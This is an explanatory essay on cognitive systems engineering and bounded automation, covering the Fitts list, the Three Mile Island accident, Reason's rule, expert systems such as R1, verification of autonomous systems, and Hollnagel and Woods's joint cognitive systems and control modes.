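# Cognitive systems engineering and the practice of limiting automation to well-defined tasks

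## How automation turned operators into supervisors

Cognitive systems engineering is a design discipline that treats people and the machines they work with as one system. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and David Woods, an American human factors researcher, named it in the early 1980s. Much of its early material came from nuclear control rooms. It developed alongside an older and simpler safeguard, called bounded automation here, in which engineers automate only the tasks they can specify completely, in surroundings they can control, and leave everything else to a person. A plant can follow both, but they differ on what happens to the person left with the remaining tasks. That person's position is hard to understand without knowing the job that came before it.

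### One operator's job, before and after

Automation means giving a machine work that a person did or would otherwise have to do. A typical power plant has several hundred valves, pumps and tanks, according to *Self-reference as a problem in the control of complex systems*. Human operators had always controlled or supervised the processes in power stations and chemical plants, but machines gradually took over more of the control as the technology advanced.

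Before computers, an operator in a chemical plant might have looked after one heated vessel that had to stay at a set temperature. The operator read a thermometer, opened the steam valve a little, waited for the vessel to respond, then read again and corrected. Because controlling the temperature required constant attention, the operator always had a fairly current idea of how the vessel behaved, such as that it responded slowly on cold mornings or that the valve stuck near the closed end. This work took skill. In studies cited by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), experienced operators making a step change, which means moving a process from one steady value to another, used the minimum number of actions, and the output moved smoothly.

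Now put in a computer. It reads the thermometer every second, compares the reading with a target and moves the valve. The operator types in the target and watches. Engineers call this supervisory control: a person sets goals for an automatic system, keeps an eye on it and steps in when it needs help. Bainbridge sorts what remains of the job into two tasks. The operator monitors whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, either calls someone more experienced or takes over. Taking over in turn demands hand skill, to steady the process, and diagnostic skill, to find out what has gone wrong. (She saw an irony here, since the automation removes the very practice that keeps those skills alive.)

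Automation also changed how operators learn about the vessel. They used to learn by handling it, but now they depend on what the designers chose to display. The designers in a sense help run the vessel, because the controller follows decisions they made years earlier about the conditions they could foresee.

Function allocation is deciding which functions go to people and which to machines, such as having the computer hold the temperature and the operator deal with leaks. Even one vessel has several functions to divide: sensing the temperature, comparing it with the target, choosing a correction, turning the valve, and noticing that the thermometer has failed. The best-known aid is the Fitts list of 1951, which set out what people and machines each do better. An engineer can also allocate by default, automating whatever is easy to automate and leaving the rest to the operator.

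### What engineers can write down in advance

A task is well-defined if, before the work starts, someone can write down its inputs, the actions the machine may take and the test of success. An environment is well-defined if someone can list its relevant variations in advance and keep them within limits.

A welding robot in a car factory meets both conditions. Its input is a steel panel, which a clamp holds in the same place every time. It can only follow a set path, weld at set points and use current within a set range. A weld succeeds if its strength falls within a tolerance. A fence controls the environment by keeping out people and stray trolleys, and a switch on the gate stops the arm if anyone opens it. If the fence were removed and workers could walk through, the same arm making the same welds would have a job that nobody had fully specified. Whether a task is well-defined therefore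 depends partly on the task itself and partly on what engineers build around it, such as clamps and fences.

Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in a power plant is hard to reduce to a well-defined task. The operator must first decide which of a great many instrument readings to believe, since any of them may be wrong. Written procedures cover only the faults that someone anticipated, so for others the operator may have to use equipment in a way that nobody planned. Success is also hard to judge, because an action can silence an alarm while making the underlying problem worse, and an hour may pass before anyone can tell.

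The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen began a conference paper, *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969), by saying that the designer of automatic control for a process plant has to accept that he cannot foresee everything. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016), a short history of Rasmussen's work, adds that extra equipment for very rare faults may not be worth its price. A human operator therefore stays in the plant because people are flexible enough to handle rare and abnormal cases. But in a passage that Kant quotes, Rasmussen wrote that "the human element is the imp of the system", because an inventive operator who makes a mistake is impossible to predict.

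Well-defined and ill-defined tasks arise in the same control room, sometimes within the same minute. Holding a temperature is well-defined, but working out why it will not hold usually isn't. Bounded automation gives the machine the first kind of task and the person the second, so the supervisor watches for long stretches and occasionally has to do the hardest part of the old job with very little warning.

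### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about four in the morning, the main feedwater pumps stopped. These pumps supply water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it as steam.

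The panel did not plainly show the operators that the valve was still open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

Meanwhile the emergency cooling pumps had started automatically. No instrument measured the water in the reactor vessel because, as the NRC explains, the vessel was always full in normal running. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and assumed that if it was high enough, the core was covered. The level was so high that the tank was at risk of filling completely, a condition that operators called "going solid" and had learned to avoid. Believing the core was covered, they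 cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The core was uncovered and overheated, and the Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. The harm outside the plant was slight. The NRC puts the average dose to the roughly two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

The control room made all this harder to sort out. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. The panel displayed the coolant's temperature and pressure but, as the Commission pointed out, did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was turning to steam.

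Other investigations had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but denied that this explained much. It pointed to thin training for serious accidents, procedures so confusing that an operator could read them as telling him to do the wrong thing, flaws in the control room, and the failure of the industry and its regulator to pass on a warning they already had.

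That warning is probably the best evidence against blaming the crew. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the Commission found that the operators also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because they trusted the level. Carelessness is a poor explanation for two crews at different plants making the same mistake from the same reading. Nothing serious happened at Davis-Besse because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the supplier wrote a memorandum urging that operators get clear instructions, but they got none.

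Yet people had, and still have, a strong habit of blaming accidents on the carelessness of whoever was nearest. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe how investigators tend to stop looking for causes once they find a person who could have acted differently. Knowing the outcome makes this worse. In one experiment they cite, anaesthesiologists judged identical care substandard when the patient had come to harm and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Woods helped found cognitive systems engineering and so has a stake in this argument, but the Commission reached a similar view of this accident from its own investigation.

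A better theory of error already existed in 1979. More than thirty years earlier, as Woods and Cook recount, Paul Fitts (of the Fitts list) and his colleague Jones had studied crashes that investigators blamed on pilot error. They found that pilots misread instruments and worked the wrong controls in regular ways because of the design of the displays and the layout of the cockpit. That theory accounts well enough for the trouble with indicators on the back of a panel, but less well for the valve light, which the operators read correctly. The signal to close the valve had been sent. They went wrong in inferring from it that the valve was shut, and then from a full pressurizer that the core was covered. Each inference would have seemed reasonable on an ordinary day. A fuller theory had to explain how trained people could build a coherent but wrong picture of the plant from readings they had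 seen correctly, and keep to it for two hours while other readings were inconsistent with it.

None of this settles how much to automate. The emergency pumps started correctly and people turned them down, so an engineer could fairly conclude that the machine should have kept control. But the division of labour in that plant was based on a list of anticipated accidents. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had paid far less attention to small, slow leaks, in which the operator's actions decide the outcome. Yet a 1974 reactor safety study had found small breaks much more likely than large ones, and the Commission estimated from its figures that an accident like this one "should have been expected" within the 400-odd reactor-years that American plants had already run.

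### Research that began before the accident

Rasmussen's research on control rooms began before the Three Mile Island accident, although some popular accounts place it afterward, and many treat the accident as the start of cognitive systems engineering. Rasmussen worked in the electronics department at Risø, the Danish national laboratory for nuclear energy, and according to Kant, he took up the problem of reliability in 1961. The earliest reports were about instruments, and the work expanded to include the operator during the 1960s. By February 1968, Rasmussen (1968) was treating fully automatic monitoring as a separate topic in *On the Reliability of Process Plants and Instrumentation Systems*. The paper on accident records followed a year later.

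*Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) reviews the department's empirical work. Its staff gathered operating experience from a prototype digital console in a research reactor, watched professionals find electronic faults and run a conventional power plant, and analysed more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Experiments on data presentation to process operators in diagnostic tasks* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1972) tested ways of displaying plant data to people who had to find a fault, a situation close to that of the Three Mile Island crew seven years later. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) cites reviews of major failures in which the human element was judged to play a major role in 70 percent of cases.

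The accident changed the pace of this work. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, traces the field's principles to European studies from the decade before 1979. Sanderson also reports that after the accident, Hollnagel, Rasmussen and a colleague built a framework for analysing how operators perform, which they meant as a practical tool for engineers. Hollnagel and Woods published the discipline's founding paper in 1983.

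Engineers who favour bounded automation address the supervisor's problem by limiting machines to tasks and settings that someone can specify in advance. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to treat the operator, the panel and the controller as a single system and to judge how well the whole system copes. In a compromise between these approaches, designers choose a level of automation for each function, from full human control to full machine control.

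## The case for automating only what can be specified in advance

The Fitts list came out of planning for air traffic control. Around 1950, airliners were converging on the same few American runways, and delays in heavy traffic occasionally ran to several hours. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a new control system, paid for a study of what research on human abilities the system would need. Ten psychologists wrote the study, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They thought that before any detailed design, planners had to decide which functions people should perform and which machines should perform.

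They outlined four systems that the country might build. In the first, machines would do everything, and people would only make and maintain them. In the second, machines would do everything while a person watched. In the third, machines would do most of the work, but people would keep certain critical functions. In the fourth, human controllers would keep making the decisions, with better displays and computers to help them. To choose among these, a planner needed a general account of what people and machines each do better.

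### The Fitts list

Their answer was a list of 11 statements. Six favour people for detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general principle, and exercising judgement. The other five favour machines for responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

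The examples behind the list are simple. A person can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and can recognise his own car in any light, dusty or clean, from any angle. In a flight experiment, psychologists blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls, and an autopilot would have been much faster. Controllers often ask pilots to confirm that they have understood a message, because nobody can be sure that a person has noticed and remembered a particular fact.

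Fitts and colleagues warned alongside their list that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They were right to include this warning. For example, they wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, and machine learning now does a good deal of that. By 1962 Fitts himself thought the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

The text around the list contains a more durable argument. A machine is only as flexible as its designer made it, and it will attempt only the kinds of solution the designer planned. It can deduce faster than any person, but someone has to supply the rules first. So to the extent that engineers can't reduce an operation to pre-set procedures, "we need people around who can make judgments". This is already more or less the argument for bounded automation, and it doesn't depend on whether people or machines have sharper eyesight.

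The same reasoning led Fitts and colleagues to propose that machines should monitor people, a job most people would have given to a human. Someone who watches an automatic system for hours with little to do gets bored and inattentive, and sometimes falls asleep. Fitts and colleagues wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone, in the air or on the ground, to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mostly automatic devices guarding against collisions. The rule against putting two aircraft in one block suits a machine because someone can write it down in full, whereas deciding which of six delayed aircraft should land first in worsening weather may call for judgement.

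### Reason's rule

In 1987 the British psychologist James Reason summarized the case as a rule. A machine should perform any task that people can describe exactly, in mathematical terms. Any other task needs what Reason called the ill-defined flexibility of a human being.

He meant this as a criticism. He thought the Fitts list had failed because of a paradox that Fitts himself had noticed in 1962. If a psychologist can describe exactly how a person performs some function, that description is a model, and an engineer could presumably use it to build a machine that performs the function as well or better. People would then keep only the tasks that nobody yet understands, and comparing human and mechanical strengths would no longer help in dividing up the work.

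An engineer who favours bounded automation can accept the paradox and still keep the rule, because a design team can check now whether anyone has specified a task, while the relative abilities of people and machines change with every generation of hardware. The rule also has a weakness, since machines now perform many tasks that nobody has specified exactly. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives translation as an example of an application where AI trained on data does particularly well and a concise specification is difficult or impossible to write.

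Reason's rule has failed as a forecast of what machines would be able to do, but I think it survives as a guide to what an engineer can vouch for. A program may translate very well, but nobody can say in advance what would count as a correct translation of every sentence, so the program can be checked only against samples and opinion. This hardly matters when a tourist is translating a menu. Cognitive systems engineers object to the rule for a different reason, which is that automating even a well-described task changes the work that people keep.

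### Fences and narrow subjects

The welding robot behind its fence fits Reason's rule closely. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it, because the danger depends heavily on who can come within the arm's reach. In normal running the robot does not move while anyone can be inside the fence, so the designer avoids the very hard problem of making it recognise a person, predict where she is going and judge how hard it may touch her.

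*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which a robot on an overhead gantry works near a human operator. Instead of a fence, the engineers used a software monitor to check that the robot kept a separation distance from the operator as it worked. They derived this distance from standards for robots that work alongside people.

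Software developers used a similar approach in the 1980s by restricting the subject instead of the space. An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge, often in the form of if-then rules, to problems in one field. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) thought such programs had raised unrealistic expectations, and in *Expert Systems* they gave guidelines for picking tasks that had a chance of success.

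They suggested that a suitable task takes an expert an hour or two. A job of a few minutes probably needs simpler technology, and one of more than a few hours probably draws on too much knowledge to contain. Experts should already deal with the problem routinely, and there should be plenty of past cases for testing the program, which rules out problems that come up only every six months. They called common sense a "tar pit" and warned against tasks that require a program to understand English, complicated spatial arrangements or human intentions. When asked to consider a system for designing device controllers, they followed their own advice and declined after finding that every controller had unique requirements.

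Bobrow and colleagues' main success story was R1, a program that the Digital Equipment Corporation developed with a group at Carnegie Mellon University. Digital's VAX computers typically had about 90 components, and a customer's order could easily leave something out or combine parts that did not fit. R1 took the order, worked out what to add or substitute, and drew diagrams showing how everything went together. Its first prototype, in 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. After more than 50 person-years of work, it had about 3,500 rules and was configuring over 97 percent of the orders for one line of VAX machines. Bobrow and colleagues report that the staff who used to do this by hand became more productive and happier because they could concentrate on the interesting problems, which is the result that advocates of bounded automation hope for.

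R1, however, did not start from a complete specification. Bobrow and colleagues acknowledged that with expert systems, unlike ordinary software, nobody knows exactly what the program can do, or how, until someone builds it. They advised developers to write a prototype and expect to throw almost all of it away. R1's task also grew after the prototype, with about 15 percent of the added rules widening it to cover things such as laying out cables. The developers started with a narrow subject, a supply of routine cases and a fairly clear idea of what a good answer looked like. That is a much weaker safeguard than a full specification, and perhaps it was enough only because a bad answer meant nothing worse than a late delivery.

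They also describe a case in which changing the equipment worked better than automating the task. Developers at Xerox spent three months on an expert system for diagnosing faults in a disk unit, which was hard to repair because it had several controller boards that could each fail in their own way. The project then paused for another three months. By the time it resumed, a new disk with a single board had replaced the old one, and technicians no longer needed the expert system because they could just swap the board.

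### What the engineer can claim

Restricting a machine to a fenced area or a narrow subject makes its job easier. It also lets an engineer make a claim about every case inside the boundary, including untested ones. To make such a claim, the engineer first writes down the inputs, outputs, test of success and operating conditions that make the job well-defined.

Suppose a simple controller for a heated vessel, like the one in the old chemical plant, sets the valve position using only two numbers: a thermometer reading in whole degrees from 0 to 200, and a whole-degree target from 40 to 90 chosen by the operator. There are 201 × 51, or 10,251, possible combinations. A test program can run through all of them, and if every one passes, the engineer knows how the controller will respond to any input it is allowed to receive.

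Adding 20 on/off switches multiplies the number of combinations by 2²⁰, or about a million, bringing the total to nearly 11 billion. In general, *n* features with two values each divide the operating conditions into 2ⁿ cells. Rueß and Burton judge that drawing test cases from every cell is prohibitively expensive in many of the settings that interest developers. This rapid growth is a large part of the argument for narrow automation, because each two-valued feature a designer removes halves the number of cases. A fence that keeps people out removes every feature that describes where they are standing and which way they are walking.

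Where there are too many cases to try, an engineer can sometimes prove the claim instead. Rueß and Burton use the example of an automatic emergency brake in a car. Let *S* be a set of situations that engineers know to be safe, for instance those in which the car can still stop before it reaches the vehicle ahead. Let *EB*(*S*) be all the situations that can result when the brake acts on a situation in *S*. The engineer has to show that

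*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*

which means that every one of those resulting situations is also in *S*. If the car starts in *S*, one braking action leaves it in *S*, the next action does the same, and so on for as long as the braking lasts. The proof covers every combination of speed and distance in the set, and nobody has to drive them all.

However, the claim is conditional, meaning that the result follows if certain conditions hold. Specifications often take this form, which Farrell and colleagues describe as a pattern in which the system assumes some properties and in return guarantees others. If the proof about the brake assumes a dry road and the road is icy, the proof is still correct, but it is no longer a reason to expect the car to stop. Farrell and colleagues warn that operating outside the known assumptions can invalidate earlier verification.

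A less obvious requirement is that the specification capture what people actually wanted. A controller can hold a vessel at the specified temperature and still ruin the batch if that temperature is wrong. Rueß and Burton discuss a recent proposal for judging safety that lists this requirement separately from whether the system does what it is supposed to do under foreseeable conditions and whether it causes unacceptable harm.

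The machine also has to match the engineer's model of it. In one project that Farrell and colleagues review, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that catches debris in orbit. They checked some by proof and others with monitors that ran alongside the software, first in simulation and then on a physical test rig. The monitors could detect faults the engineers had planted. But the tests also showed that the hardware could not meet some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

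The condition can itself be useful to a plant operator, because it marks when to stop relying on the machine. If the thermometer suddenly reads 230, the controller can go to a safe state and call a person.

### Three supports, and what learning does to them

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering depends on three conditions. A responsible human operator must be available as a fallback. The machine must behave deterministically, giving the same response whenever it is in the same state and receives the same input, so that test results are good evidence of how it will behave later. The operating context must be well defined, so that engineers can estimate the risks beforehand. Certification rules also require complete and correct specifications before the system goes into operation.

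Rueß and Burton argue that none of the three is still reliable for AI systems. Their reasons are good, but not all of them concern learning. The human fallback fails for an emergency brake because the brake must act faster than any driver could, and that would be just as true of a brake that ran entirely on hand-written rules.

Learning does more damage to determinism. A trained neural network that nobody alters can give the same output for the same input every time, but a tiny change to an image, sometimes to a single pixel, can change how the network classifies it. A test on one image may therefore be poor evidence about another that looks identical to a person. If the system keeps learning in service, an earlier test result may not even apply to the same image. Conventional software can have similar problems. Rueß and Burton mention a NASA study of ordinary software that controlled a car's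 acceleration. The study found possible timing conflicts between parts of the program and concluded that the software was untestable.

A well-defined context is the hardest requirement to meet, because developers often turn to learning systems when they can't list the conditions in advance. Saidi (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*: engineers have long known how to design machines for well-defined, repetitive tasks, and the main difficulty now is making systems work safely in environments that nobody fully knew at design time.

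Engineers can recover some of what they have lost by restricting what the learning component does, much as some researchers propose keeping AI in general narrow. They can also pair it with a conventional controller and a monitor that switches to that controller whenever the learning component selects an unsafe action. This is close to the 1951 suggestion about air traffic, except that the unreliable controller is now software. Car makers can collect driving scenarios in the hope of covering nearly everything a car will encounter, which Rueß and Burton compare to laying a "digital rail". Or a team can stop using AI for the task and return to well-understood methods.

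Rueß and Burton accept that such measures can sometimes make it responsible to use traditional safety methods. But they doubt the measures have much of a future, because such measures suit only a small class of systems and give up most of the autonomy and self-learning that people want from AI. They would rather have engineers measure a system's uncertainty and keep it within tolerable limits, though they admit their outline of this approach is speculative in places.

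### How constrained today's systems are

Practice seems to have stayed closer to that restricted class than Rueß and Burton might have expected. In their report of June 2026, Farrell and colleagues conclude that most deployed autonomous systems work under significant constraints on their surroundings, the people they interact with, or both. A maintenance robot at a solar farm, for instance, works inside a fenced site and has little contact with people. Developers of driverless cars call their list of permitted conditions an operational design domain. Farrell and colleagues see many such limits as deliberate and appropriate choices that make it feasible to deploy a system safely and certify it.

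The evidence for "most" is weak. The conclusion came out of a five-day workshop in June 2024, where 30 participants heard talks and discussed 11 case studies in small groups. Many participants specialised in proving properties of software, and may well notice constraints more readily than other people. Several of the case studies were prototypes or competition entries, so they show little about what is in everyday use. One was DAISY, a system that applies rules specified by clinicians to help sort patients in hospital emergency departments. It leaves the final decision to the clinician, and its developers had not yet evaluated it with real patients. The conclusion is best taken as informed opinion about how engineers work, and it is two years older than the report's date suggests.

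The workshop gave some indication that constraining a system reduces how much it needs checking. One group scored systems from 0 to 5 on how much checking each needed for properties such as safety, security, fairness and respect for social norms. A fully autonomous car scored high on every property because it would operate in fairly open surroundings among people. A factory robot and a fire-fighting drone scored much lower because their surroundings were constrained and they could do only a few things. The group called these scores subjective, but they are consistent with the calculation for the vessel and its switches.

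Household robots are a difficult case for restricting automation to a controlled environment. Farrell and colleagues point out that such a robot has to deal with adults, children and pets, in homes that differ and keep changing. Shutting it in a room by itself would make it much safer, but it would then be of very little use.

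## Hollnagel and Woods's case for designing people and machines as one system

Hollnagel and Woods thought designers spent too much effort dividing work between a person and a machine, and too little finding out how well the two together kept a process under control. They started from the situation in a control room, where the operators are part of how the plant runs. A welding robot can be fenced off because nobody needs to be inside the fence while it welds, but an engineer who shut the operators out of a control room would have nobody left to handle the faults that no one wrote down.

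### From reactor research to a new discipline

Hollnagel and Woods both worked on nuclear power. Woods finished a doctorate in psychology at Purdue University in 1979, then spent nine years as an engineer at the research centre of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, improving control room displays. Hollnagel had spent part of the 1970s criticising the dominant view in his field, which treated the mind as a device that receives information, processes it and responds. *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems* (Goodstein, 1985), a Nordic report on computer aids for control rooms, lists him at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The two had been collaborating since 1979, according to *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of their later books.

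By 1982 Hollnagel thought that technology had produced systems too complex for either control theory or human factors research to deal with, as he and the Danish engineer Morten Lind wrote in *Self-reference as a problem in the control of complex systems*. Woods later recalled that he and Hollnagel wrote their own proposal in the second half of 1981. Risø published it as a report in February 1982, and a journal published the same text in 1983 as "Cognitive Systems Engineering: New wine in new bottles". A fortieth-anniversary panel, *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part I* (2023), calls the paper "arguably" the beginning of the field. The qualification is fair, since Rasmussen's group had by then been studying operators for well over a decade.

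The abstract of *Cognitive systems engineering*, reprinted with the full text as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), proposes studying the thinking that work with machines requires. Earlier studies had mostly dealt with the physical side of the work, such as whether an operator could reach a switch or read a dial. Hollnagel and Woods pointed out that operators use a mental model of the machine, and that the machine contains an image of the operator, which the designer should try to match to the real operator. The alarm system at Three Mile Island, for instance, suited an imaginary operator who could take in 100 alarms at once.

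Two books called *Joint Cognitive Systems* followed much later. The 2005 volume, with Hollnagel as main author, covers theory, and the 2006 volume, with Woods as main author, covers practical cases.

### Two ways to read the name

The American psychologist Donald Norman was already using a very similar term. As Hollnagel and Woods were finishing their paper, they saw a draft of his called "Steps toward Cognitive Engineering". Norman later described cognitive engineering as a type of applied cognitive science, in which designers use what researchers know about the mind to build better machines. One of his stated goals, which Flach (2017) quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, was to produce systems that are "pleasant, even fun".

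Hollnagel and Woods kept the separate name "cognitive systems engineering" because they did not want their work to be mistaken for applied psychology. In applied psychology, a psychologist studies the person, an engineer builds the machine, and the two collaborate on the interface. Hollnagel and Woods thought this division left out the behaviour that appears only when the person and the machine work together.

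In a blog post that Flach quotes, Hollnagel pointed out that "cognitive systems engineering", the name he and Woods use, can mean either systems engineering done from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. Suppose a plant needs a new alarm system. A team doing the first follows the usual engineering process and adds a psychologist to check that the alarms don't overload anyone's memory. A team doing the second treats the crew, the alarms, the procedures and the controller as the system it is designing, and might conclude that the plant needs a different shift pattern more than new alarms. Hollnagel and Woods always meant the second, but Flach complains that many people who use the name still practise the first.

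The gap may be smaller in practice than the dispute suggests. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Wilson, Helton and Wiggins (2012) still define the field as applying cognitive psychology and related disciplines to human-machine systems. But they also call for close study of workers in their actual workplace, which is what Hollnagel and Woods wanted.

### What counts as a cognitive system

In 1983, Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals, manipulates symbols and uses knowledge of the world to guide its actions. It can see a problem in more than one way, and it can use knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. They thought that people obviously met this definition and that machines might. They wrote that a person and a machine, regarded as a whole, were "definitely a cognitive system".

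That conclusion is less impressive than it sounds, because if a person qualifies as a cognitive system, a person holding a hammer probably does too. It becomes interesting only if a person and a machine together can do things, or fail in ways, that nobody could have predicted by studying each separately.

By 2005 they had dropped most of these conditions, including symbol manipulation and knowledge of self. They now defined a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour in the light of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is, loosely, disorder, so an anti-entropic system keeps something in order that would otherwise drift, such as the temperature of a vessel or the course of a ship. An observer can apply this definition by watching what a system does, without establishing what goes on inside it. The new definition fits Hollnagel's objection to treating the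 mind as an information processor better than the 1983 wording did, because "symbol manipulation" was the language of the view he opposed.

Sanderson quotes a looser version of the definition from later in the same book, "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior". A basic thermostat seems to meet it, because it keeps a room warm, but probably fails the version that mentions experience, because it always responds to a cold room in the same way. The books' main argument does not depend on whether a thermostat qualifies, but under the looser definition, calling a machine a cognitive system conveys little about how capable it is.

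Sanderson describes a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system combined with at least one other cognitive system, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot and a pilot with a paper checklist. The argument for designing people and machines as one system therefore doesn't require the machine to be intelligent, although Woods applied it to expert systems in a 1985 paper.

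### A pilot and an autopilot

In an invented example, a twin-engined airliner is cruising at night on autopilot when its right engine starts to lose power very gradually. The aircraft tends to turn and roll to the right, so the autopilot moves the controls the other way, correcting more as the engine weakens. The wings stay level and the heading stays on target until the autopilot can correct no further. It then sounds a warning and disconnects, and the aircraft rolls sharply to the right.

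An engineer who checks each part separately will find little wrong. The autopilot met its specification: it held the heading until it reached its limit and gave a warning. The displays showed the true heading and engine readings, and the pilot could read them and knew how to fly on one engine. Yet together they nearly lost the aircraft, because the autopilot's corrections hid the evidence the pilot needed. If she had been flying by hand, she would have felt the controls getting heavier on one side long before the roll.

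If the engineer thinks of this as an interface problem, the obvious remedy is a louder warning. Someone who takes the pilot and autopilot as the unit will ask when the pair began to lose control, which was perhaps ten minutes earlier. A better design might then show the pilot how much correction the autopilot is applying, or alert her when it exceeds the normal amount. (Woods and others later drew up requirements for machines that work as members of a team, which include signals of this sort.)

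The 2005 book distinguishes between tools used as amplifiers and tools used as interpreters. An amplifier extends what a person can do while leaving her in touch with the work. An interpreter handles all communication between the person and the work, so her understanding depends on what the machine shows her and may be shallow. The book uses this distinction to describe what changed when the pilot stopped flying by hand, and Bade considers it one of the book's most important analyses. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to build amplifiers, but they also thought that the more advanced a machine becomes, the more likely people are to use it as an interpreter.

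The advice is hard to follow completely, because an autopilot is partly meant to spare the pilot from feeling every movement of the controls. Designers can only choose which information to give back, and to choose well they have to guess which faults will matter.

Treating people and machines as one system also means deciding where that system ends. Hollnagel (2023), in the slides *Human factors in control*, argues that the joint system must include everything that is important for keeping control and that the system can itself control. On an airliner, that covers the pilots, the autopilot and the flight management computer. Weather is just as important, but nobody on board can control it, so the system should deal with it indirectly if possible, for example by carrying spare fuel. Things the crew can adjust but that are irrelevant to control, such as the reading lights, may be inside or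 outside the system. The slides also place the cockpit within a larger joint system for managing air traffic, which includes other aircraft.

This approach is sensible, but it gives an analyst considerable freedom. After an accident, someone can nearly always draw the system's boundary more widely and find that the larger system failed. An analyst can avoid this problem by drawing the boundary before testing a design.

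The central claim, that nobody can predict joint performance from the parts, is testable. An experimenter could score pilots without an autopilot and the autopilot without a pilot on a set of simulated flights, use those scores to predict how each pilot will do with the autopilot, and then test them together. If the predictions were good across many kinds of fault, designers could safely go on testing parts separately. The result matters a great deal for bounded automation, because a proof that the autopilot meets its specification in every permitted condition does not cover the pilot.

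### Sharing functions instead of dividing them

Bounded automation gives each function to either the machine or the person. Hollnagel recommends that designers let these assignments overlap, so that either the pilot or the autopilot, for example, can hold the heading and take over from the other as conditions change. He calls this function congruence. Its drawback is that the person and the machine must each keep track of which of them is doing a shared job.

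Hollnagel also describes what happens when a machine takes over the watching, the acting or both. If the machine acts while a person watches, small deviations are corrected better, but the person may stop understanding the process. If the machine watches while a person acts, the job is less monotonous, but the person's attention may decline. If the machine does both, this is effective in the conditions its designers planned for, but the person loses understanding and skill. Hollnagel thus accepts a fair amount of the case for bounded automation, whose advocates want machines to run alone only in planned conditions. They disagree about the remaining conditions, when someone with less understanding and skill has to take over.

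The slides criticise the Fitts list for describing human and machine abilities without regard to context. They then state that people are good at anticipatory control (acting before a problem arises) and that technology is good at compensatory control (correcting a deviation once it appears), which is itself a Fitts list with two entries. It may well be a better list, but machines now do plenty of forecasting, so the claim about people could become outdated as quickly as the older claim about inductive reasoning did.

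### Losing control and getting it back

Hollnagel's contextual control model, part of the 2005 book, describes how orderly an operator's choice of actions is. It starts from a loop in which the operator's understanding guides what she does and where she looks, and what she notices of the events that follow changes her understanding. Hollnagel and Woods stressed that people search for and select information, whereas standard theories had them responding to whatever appeared. When events come faster than the operator can keep up with, the loop breaks down and her choice of actions becomes less orderly. Hollnagel named four modes of control, which differ in how orderly the choice of actions is.

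| Mode | Time available, as the operator feels it | Goals in mind | How the operator chooses the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Far too little | One | Almost at random |
| Opportunistic | Barely enough | One or two | By habit, or by whatever stands out |
| Tactical | Limited but enough | Several | By a known plan or procedure |
| Strategic | Plenty | Several, including distant ones | By predicting how things will develop |

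The pilot of the airliner with the failing engine might pass through all four control modes. Before the autopilot disconnects, she is in strategic control, comparing the fuel with the forecast at her destination. When the aircraft rolls, she is in scrambled control for a few seconds. She pulls on the controls, stops, and reaches for the switch to turn the autopilot back on, although it has just failed to control the aircraft. Then she sees the horizon tilting on her display and levels the wings. This is opportunistic control, because she is responding to the most obvious thing in front of her and does not yet know why the aircraft rolled.

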